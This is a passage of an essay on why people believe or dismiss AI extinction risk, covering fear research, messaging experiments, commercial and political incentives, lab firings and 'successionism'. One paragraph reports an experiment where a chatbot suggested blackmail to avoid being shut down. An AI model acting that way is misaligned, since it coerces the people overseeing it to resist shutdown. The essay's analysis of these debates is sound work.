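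One reader objected to the test itself. Suppose you are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying every combination at one per second takes about 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but you should certainly hurry. Another reader replied that Smith meant the pounding heart of someone facing a spear, which wouldn't help with the lock either. That seems right, but it also weakens Smith's conclusion, because a prisoner whose heart pounds uselessly is still correct about the thirst.

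### "Death with Dignity"

Smith thought the mood on LessWrong darkened during 2022, and he partly credited Yudkowsky, admiring how he "weaves terror and insight together". On 1 April that year, Yudkowsky announced that nobody was going to solve alignment in time, so MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival on a logarithmic scale, so doubling tiny odds adds as much dignity as doubling larger ones, and there is always something worth doing. He also warned against telling strategic falsehoods and against adopting hopeful assumptions merely because the gloomy ones seem to leave nothing to try.

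Some people took the post as a joke because of its date, and one reader needed a long time to decide whether its author meant it. Those who took it seriously reacted in different ways. One felt they were "going crazy" at seeing it so popular, and didn't expect it to make them happier or more productive. Another said that the post and an unconvincing research plan they had read elsewhere had persuaded them that nobody knew what to do, and they set aside four days to think about alignment. A third decided they couldn't leave the problem to experts and was rather cheerful about it. Another person expected the post to harm some readers psychologically.

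Despair can also affect which plans look sensible. One commenter asked about desperate strategies that people had earlier rejected as too risky, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight". Someone replied that if such plans failed, they could destroy whatever hope remained. Another commenter explained that a reckless plan looks rational to someone who assumes there is no other way, and that people can assume this without noticing, by failing to ask whether anybody else might think of something.

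These comments are good evidence that the post affected people emotionally, and in different ways. They are much weaker evidence that it changed beliefs, because hardly anyone reported an estimate from before and after reading it. One reader of Smith's essay suspected that everyone around the forum was becoming convinced of shorter timelines without enough evidence, and tentatively blamed the panic.

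### Dread, anger and estimates of risk

For decades, psychologists have studied how feelings affect people's estimates of risk, mostly for dangers other than AI. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, voluntary and controllable they were. The ratings mostly varied along two dimensions. Slovic called the first dread, which combined lack of control, the potential for mass death and the gut feeling itself. The second was how unfamiliar and hard to observe the hazard was. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. In Slovic's 1987 review, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards. Experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely, ranked it twentieth.

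An AI takeover would probably score near the top on both dimensions, so we would expect people who picture it vividly to rate it as very risky. They could still be right, because some of the things that make people dread a risk are good reasons for concern, and yearly deaths are a useless measure of a disaster that could happen only once.

Slovic also helped develop the idea of the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like it overall. In experiments published in 2000, he, Melissa Finucane and others gave people information about only the benefits or only the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. Reading that the benefits were high tended to make people think the risks were lower, though the text hadn't mentioned risk. When rushed, people were more likely to judge that a technology with high benefits had low risks, and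 vice versa. The shortcut should mislead AI enthusiasts as readily as pessimists. Someone who loves what a chatbot does for them may feel that it can't be dangerous, without having learned anything about its dangers.

Fear and anger are both bad feelings, but fear tends to come with uncertainty and helplessness, while anger comes with certainty about who is to blame and a feeling of control. Lerner and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, therefore predicted that the two would push risk estimates in opposite directions. They tested this on 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Security Perception* (2008), the researchers report that pilot tests had identified some news clips that triggered fear and others that triggered anger. Fischhoff and colleagues, who used the same survey, date it to November 2001 and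 report that respondents estimated the probabilities of eight events.

*Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reports that fear raised people's estimates of terrorism risk and anger lowered them, whether experimenters induced the emotion or people already felt it. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policies.

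People greatly overestimated the risk. On average, they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20% and the "average American's" at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). The angry participants' lower estimates were therefore closer to the truth, but only by chance. The clips contained no information about future attacks, so these participants would have given the same estimates even if a wave of attacks had been coming.

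If this carries over to AI, readers frightened by Coxon's resignation post would come away with different estimates of the risk than readers infuriated by it. People who are furious at "doomers" would then have as much reason to distrust their low estimates as terrified people have to distrust their high ones.

### Frightening and hopeful messages about AI

The closest test of fear and AI risk is *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna Roniger that probably predates 2025. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read different versions of an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One version emphasised the dangers, one described promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

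The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Estimates of how likely a catastrophe was within five or ten years followed the same pattern. The frightening article also increased support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. The hopeful one did so slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers also found the hopeful article more credible, and it left them more confident that regulation would work.

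These results don't settle whether fear itself raised the estimates. People who reported more fear also saw more risk, which suggests that it did. But Roniger asked about their feelings after they had read the article, and someone who found the argument convincing would be frightened for that reason. She wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion. The hopeful version reported work to reduce the risk, which is a reason to lower one's estimate whatever one feels. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

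More recent studies find that what people read or hear about AI can change their opinions in one sitting, but they don't isolate emotion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk and answered questions before and after. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result on society was about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't, and the result on safety testing about 37 times. The result was inconclusive on whether humans will lose control of AI, a question much closer to belief in doom. The questions on that topic were different before and after, which makes a change harder to detect. The study didn't measure fear, and this part of it had no control group.

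Probability estimates did move at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then took questions and counterarguments for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 attendees' answers from before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

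Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, the audience had chosen to come, and there was again no control group or measure of emotion. Even if fear caused the whole change, it multiplied the average odds by only about 1.3, whereas moving from an estimate of 10% to one of 95% multiplies them by 171. Years of fear might have a larger effect than one evening.

Reassurance can shift policy views too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. Roniger's hopeful article increased support for regulation, probably because its hope depended on people acting on the danger. So knowing only that a message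 is hopeful isn't enough to predict its effect.

### Fear that makes people look away

Fear can also stop people from believing in a danger. One reader of Smith's essay had been terrified since the age of five by knowing that everyone dies, and coped mainly by learning not to think about it. Someone who handled fear of AI this way might say the risk was tiny without ever looking at the arguments.

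Some campaigners think most of the public responds to warnings of extinction from AI by pushing them away. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want people to demand action on AI, argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and push the reminder away. They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last overall.

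The test is decent evidence about what motivates people, but it doesn't show that they are in denial. A person may pick the message about jobs because losing a job seems more likely than extinction, or because a politician could prevent job losses. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public can't face the idea. The evidence for the theory is also weaker than they suggest. In 2022 Many Labs 4, a replication project across 21 laboratories, found no sign of one of the theory's classic effects.

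At its worst, the charge of denial has the same fault as Smith's diagnosis. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the EA Forum, argues that AI will inevitably exterminate humanity and that people reject this because they can't cope with it emotionally. The essay lists "There are too many unknowns" among the psychological defence mechanisms, but that is a good objection that a calm person could make.

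Research on climate change hints that the kind of fear matters. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge et al., 2026) measured ten emotions in 418 people in the UK. Support for climate policy rose with fear and fell with dread. None of the emotions predicted whether people believed in climate change, perhaps because nearly everyone in the sample already did. The findings are only correlational, but they fit the mixed reception of "Death with Dignity", which motivated some readers to work and left others miserable.

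### Which came first, the fear or the belief?

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, wrote in a 2020 essay that over 12 years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take scenarios of superhuman AI seriously. She guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some no longer felt entitled to rest, or agonised over whether they could buy a hot cocoa when the money might help save the world. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach.

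Salamon describes the distress as following the belief. A commenter on Smith's essay cited the same people as examples of his fear game. Salamon's observations can't show which came first, because she met these people when the change was already under way and had no record of how anxious they had been before.

The two accounts predict different things. If fear causes the belief, anxious people should end up with higher estimates of the risk than calm people who hear the same arguments. Good news about AI safety shouldn't comfort the anxious people for long, and they may start to dread some other catastrophe instead. If the fear follows from the belief, good news that lowers someone's estimate should also calm them.

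The most telling test would be to reduce people's fear without changing their reasons for it, and see whether their estimates of AI risk fall. Researchers could recruit people who are very pessimistic about AI and very distressed, and randomly choose half to get help with the distress straight away while the rest wait. The help mustn't involve arguing about AI, which rules out any therapy that challenges the catastrophic thought. Exercise might do, and one of Smith's readers recommended it for breaking the cycle of stress. If the treated group became calmer and its estimates fell further than the other group's, fear had been keeping them high. If it became calmer but its estimates didn't change, the fear was probably a result of the estimates.

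So far, the only evidence of this kind is anecdotal. Smith calmed down and still thinks there is a real problem. A reader who had once lived the way Smith described said that getting sober was good advice, and that AI may still kill everyone. Another forum member, who partly worried that the whole community was suffering from "a form of group mental illness", found that the calmer they were, the healthier it seemed to acknowledge the risk. These accounts count against the idea that the belief is only fear. But people whose belief disappeared along with their fear have little reason to keep commenting on LessWrong. Also, none of the three gave a probability, and someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 20% could truthfully say that they still take the risk seriously.

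Fear and belief may also strengthen each other. Suppose a person hears the arguments, puts the risk at 20%, lies awake over it for a year and ends up at 60%. Successful treatment for the fear might bring their estimate back down to about 20%, the figure they first reached from the arguments.

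## Who gains from belief in AI doom, and who gains from dismissing it?

People with enough to gain can warn of AI doom or dismiss it regardless of how worried they are. Critics have accused people who warn of catastrophe of advertising a product, lobbying for rules that protect big companies, distracting from present harms, and preaching a religion. People who dismiss the danger also have money, careers and reputations at stake.

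### Doom as advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. He says Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these men imply AI is so dangerous because they are so brilliant. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

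Michael Serazio (2026) explains in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* how warnings of doom can help sell AI. If AI could end civilisation, a customer may conclude that it can certainly handle office email. Richard Seymour argues similarly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on a product's hype and adds to it. Neither writer accuses Coxon of lying. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell "intentional or not", and Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith.

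Proof that they are sincere therefore wouldn't answer this version of the claim, which depends on whether talk of extinction brings in customers or investors. The evidence that it does is thin. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In those he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. When AI companies pay for advertising, they seem to sell convenience. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has complained that end-of-the-world messages scare investors off, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Warns AI 'End‑of‑World' Talk Is Scaring Investors and Slowing Safety*. Huang wants investment in AI to continue, so he would have little reason to complain if doom talk were attracting it.

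Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's estimate, weeks before Anthropic's flotation, as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The warnings clearly didn't ruin the sale. In November the Associated Press called the flotation the biggest ever, and the first day's trading valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. But Anthropic also had popular products, and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched if Hubinger had kept quiet. A salesman would be glad for customers to hear that AI is powerful, but less glad for them to hear Hubinger's point that its makers can't control it, because a business that buys an AI agent wants it to do as it is told.

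The belief is also older than the companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in tech. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company to promote. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

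So the belief can't have come from marketing, though it helped create the companies. Seymour notes that fear of rogue AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

Some believers have risked a lot of money for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in equity. His refusal is strong evidence against the cruder charge that the warnings are a deliberate lie to raise share prices. It doesn't count against Serazio's version, since a company can benefit from a former employee's warning even if he risked money to give it.

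### Baptists and bootleggers

In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen argued that sincere believers in AI doom are giving cover to executives who want regulation that protects them from competition. He compared the believers to the American Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition because they thought alcohol ruined lives, and the executives to the bootleggers who got rich because it shut down their legal competitors. He also cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers meant to restrain the big banks. He says the banks took it over and have since become much larger.

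In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has similarly questioned why people who talk of doom ask governments for rules that would "suffocate startups". Gizmodo reported his remarks sceptically but conceded that regulatory capture is a real risk.

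If large firms were using fear of AI doom to capture regulation, we would expect them to lobby for strict rules that burden small competitors most. The best evidence that this has happened is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency to license powerful models. A licensing system could easily favour companies with many lawyers.

Since then the large firms have mostly lobbied against regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, the main exception, endorsed a later California law, SB 53, but that law spares startups its heaviest duties, which apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

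Andreessen and Sacks also invest in technology companies and would lose from strict rules. To his credit, Andreessen wrote that identifying the actors and impugning their motives isn't enough, and he went on to discuss the arguments about AI.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies are in effect saying "look over here" so that people ignore environmental destruction and labour exploitation (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research into the harm their products were doing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives found a new method in 2023 by talking about future harm instead. European politicians were then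 negotiating the AI Act, a law mostly concerned with documented problems such as discrimination. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the executives' words about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met to agree on this and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked.

The claim that concern about extinction distracts from other AI harms doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in what they pay attention to. Prioritizing extinction risk, they reasoned, must therefore take attention and resources from surveillance, disinformation or jobs. It could also produce the wrong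 rules. For example, limits on publishing AI models might help contain a rogue system but would make it harder to inspect models or break up monopolies.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he also said that current problems deserve our full attention. Some of the industry's most senior people have therefore argued against talk of extinction, which counts against the idea that the industry uses such talk to distract the public.

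Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, or saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

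The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms didn't fall, and if anything rose slightly. People thought present harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, one result favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and among so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). In a larger third experiment, ratings on the same question were 0.11 points higher, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The reported p-value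 implies that the third experiment is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points at most.

So the headlines probably don't distract individual readers much, at least right after reading. Kayser-Bril and Richards are more worried about lawmakers and funders, whom the experiments didn't study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, includes the same caveat. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

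*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the institutional version as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms.

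They find little support for the supposed effects. Generative AI funding did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. Google's chief executive called biased images from Gemini "unacceptable", so companies do talk about present failures when their brand is at stake. The California governor who vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk also signed several on deepfakes and other current problems.

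On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, because a rule for today's systems may also reduce later risks. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the paper's examples. They hold up reasonably well, but they omit the most important comparison, which is with what would have happened without talk of extinction. California passed laws on deepfakes amid that talk, but it might have passed more without it. Kayser-Bril's chronology has the same gap, since ordinary lobbying could have weakened the AI Act even if nobody had talked about doom. Counts of hearings, grants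 and regulators' staff before and after 2023 would be better evidence for either side.

Some campaigners now try to lead people from concern about present harms to concern about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about jobs and children for this purpose, and their search data fit this strategy. Search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots.

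### A secular religion

In 2023 Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs that they think drives the race to build AGI. The T stands for transhumanism, the wish to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. Extropianism was a 1990s version of it. Singularitarians look forward to the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, and modern cosmists look forward to merging with machines and spreading through the universe. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

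Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. It promises immortality and a paradise in the literal heavens, and people who die too early can have their bodies frozen in hope of resurrection. The singularity resembles the Rapture, and visions of an AI apocalypse resemble the Last Judgement. Torres left an evangelical church before embracing transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later left transhumanism too.

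Critics have used the idea against very different people. Diana Wallens's *Red Lines* (2026) applies it to the employees and executives who warned of extinction in 2026. Nathalie Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) directs the word "cult" mainly at billionaires who want to build superintelligence, above all Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has promised it to investors. Andreessen is one of those billionaires, but he blamed an "apocalypse cult" of doomers after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April 2026. Torres regards all this as a dispute between people who share most of their beliefs.

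Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores parts of AI's history that don't fit. Brennan, the rationalist writer, thinks it is dishonest to group Andreessen with people who worry about AI. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to be something like the internet, while many safety advocates expect it to bring either everyone's death or immortality without scarcity.

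TESCREAL has decent support as a history of ideas. The same people met on the same mailing lists and forums, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many of his colleagues interested in AGI. TESCREAL is much less useful for explaining belief in doom. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share a faith, that faith can't explain why only one of them expects extinction. Torres rejects the whole bundle of ideologies, yet says that even in the best case the race to AGI would end with humanity marginalised and eliminated. So a person can reach a conclusion close to doom while thinking that the people best known for predicting it belong to something like a church.

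### Who pays for the warnings

Wealthy tech donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. More recently, some of the money has gone to video creators.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since it started a programme for them in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its YouTube channel, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators required 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as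 well as extinction.

The payments affect what people see and may also affect how frightening it is, although the creators have their own reasons to frighten viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper.

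It is less clear that the money leads those who receive it to believe in AI doom. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a paid post for ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". The people who run the campaigns have more at stake than he does, because an organisation that exists to prevent extinction by AI would struggle to raise money if its donors stopped worrying.

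The donors' investments may also give them a reason to oppose strict limits on AI, which would reduce the value of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's stakes in Anthropic. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI labs, but that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

### Valuations, salaries and super PACs

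AI companies mostly have a financial interest in playing the risk down. Investors would hardly value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion if they expected a government to halt its work, and the same reasoning applies to its competitors. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Only LeCun says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that he is also the one who runs a $3 billion AI company.

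Altman's public statements changed as his company grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind because models behaved better than he had feared, but the change was also convenient for a company that needed investors and wanted to avoid regulation.

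Employees have the same interest to a lesser degree, because labs pay them partly in shares. Yet pay doesn't seem to stop them from believing in the danger. According to Marks at Anthropic, concern rises with seniority, and senior people generally own more stock. Pay may have more effect on what they do about the danger. Wallens asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff answer that any rival would be less careful. That could be true, but it also gives employees who fear the technology a reason to keep their jobs and shares.

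Silicon Valley firms have also put more than $100 million into pro-AI super PACs ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump as backers, and says the committees accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress. Sacks has started his own super PAC. Donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to safety causes over a decade, so both sides are well funded, but the industry's money is aimed more directly at elections.

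### Looking foolish

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, discussed a lower-stakes motive for dismissal in her 2021 essay "Beyond fire alarms". The essay examines a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did so when two actors in the room ignored it.

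Yudkowsky concluded that people worried about AI were in the students' position. He thought that nobody wants to be the first to look alarmed, and that no fire alarm will ever make it respectable. Grace agreed that embarrassment about seeming afraid can hold people back, but she doubted that everything depends on a single alarm. People have often acted on other dangers as evidence built up, and she thought they could find ways to make fear less embarrassing in the meantime.

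Maréchal describes something similar among policy experts. She writes that political and media elites avoid discussing beliefs about superintelligence because such beliefs are too bizarre for polite company, and that until 2025 she saw no point in "debating kooks". She thinks the beliefs are dangerous nonsense, so she has no reason to exaggerate how embarrassing it is to take them seriously.

The pressure not to sound alarmed varies between social groups, and in some Berkeley friendship groups the calm person is the one who looks foolish. In public life, that pressure has probably weakened since September 2026, when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Ball complains that the presenter could only reply with a stunned "Wow. Oh my god."

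### Dissent inside the labs

Employees who speak out may lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

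Outsiders can't check the investigation, and a company can have good reasons to protect its secrets. But colleagues who saw three safety researchers dismissed may become more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Earlier evidence also suggests pressure at the company. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from reporting safety risks, as Swoboda and colleagues note, and Kokotajlo refused to sign the same year. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks gave frightening assessments in public while still employed there, so the pressure isn't equally strong everywhere.

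### Making peace with replacement

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, suggests another way people might stop worrying. His 2025 essay "The Memetics of AI Successionism" discusses why people might take up and pass on the idea that AI should replace humanity, or at least that we shouldn't mind if it does. He treats ideas a little like organisms that compete for room in people's heads.

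His answer starts with the discomfort of people who build AI while thinking it may end humanity, and of people who only expect to become obsolete. They might relieve that discomfort by deciding that humans aren't worth much anyway, that machines are our worthy children, or that nobody could have stopped it. These ideas can spread without anyone inventing them to deceive, because people pass on the versions that comfort them and forget the rest.

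Kulveit's theory is the counterpart of Smith's theory that belief in doom distracts people from pain, and it has similar weaknesses. Kulveit offers a plausible mechanism, but he didn't measure whether AI developers who feel more conflicted are more likely to welcome a successor. Successionism also isn't quite dismissal, because a successionist may agree with Yudkowsky that humanity will lose control and disagree only about whether that is bad.

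### Party politics in 2026

For much of 2026 the warnings had supporters in both American parties. In April, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer that the issue united Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right with Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the left. All four had endorsed the same declaration on AI policy, though not all of them expect extinction. Fortune argues that people giving such warnings could now draw on a public backlash, especially over data centres, that Hinton lacked when he left Google in 2023.

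Coxon's resignation made the disagreement more partisan. Most members of Congress who called for action were Democrats, although the Republican senator Ted Cruz also responded. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but he defended Coxon against people, apparently on the right, who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

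The left disagreed as well. An article for the LPE Project, which studies law and political economy, criticised Sanders for allying himself with Yudkowsky. But it acknowledged that both support a moratorium on building data centres, and that Sanders probably sees the alliance as a way to protect workers.

President Trump's position changed within weeks. On 14 September he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

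A Republican who took every cue from Trump would have believed in September that the danger was a hoax and by November that it called for guardrails. Some of that shift could be a response to news about AI, but it also came during an election campaign, as voters grew unhappier with AI companies. Democrats had an electoral reason to take up the warnings, so their agreement with Coxon isn't much better evidence about the danger than Trump's dismissal.

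The table lists the interests on both sides. "Documented" refers to whether the interest exists and affects what people say or believe, not to whether the resulting belief is wrong.

| Interest | Direction | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising AI as powerful | Towards doom | Weakly; the commercials sell convenience, and the effect on investors is unknown |
| Capturing regulation | Towards doom | Weakly since 2023; most large firms have opposed strict rules |
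| Diverting attention from present harms | Towards doom | Experiments count against it for readers; open for lawmakers and funders |
| Quasi-religious hopes and fears | Both ways | Shared history well documented; effect on estimates of risk is not |
| Grants and paid videos | Towards doom | Payments well documented; effect on belief unmeasured |
| Company valuations and pay | Towards dismissal | Sums well documented; may affect conduct more than belief |
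| Industry political spending | Towards dismissal | Well documented |
| Fear of looking foolish | Usually towards dismissal | Well documented for smoke; mostly anecdotal for AI |
| Pressure on lab employees | Towards silence | Several cases; OpenAI disputes the most recent |
| Comfort in being replaced by AI | Towards acceptance | A plausible conjecture |
| Party loyalty | Both ways | Politicians' shifts well documented; effect on voters less so |

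## Does belief about AI risk follow the arguments or the company people keep?

Members of a community that warns about AI could have come to share a high estimate of the danger in three ways. The group may have persuaded them, through friendship, status and repetition. They may have been worried already and joined because of it. Or they may have studied the subject more than most people and reached the view that anyone would reach after the same amount of study. These explanations can be called influence, selection and information. All of them may be partly true, and they apply just as well to a circle of sceptics. They differ in what they predict:

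| Explanation | Estimate on joining | Change after joining | Effect of the same arguments on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
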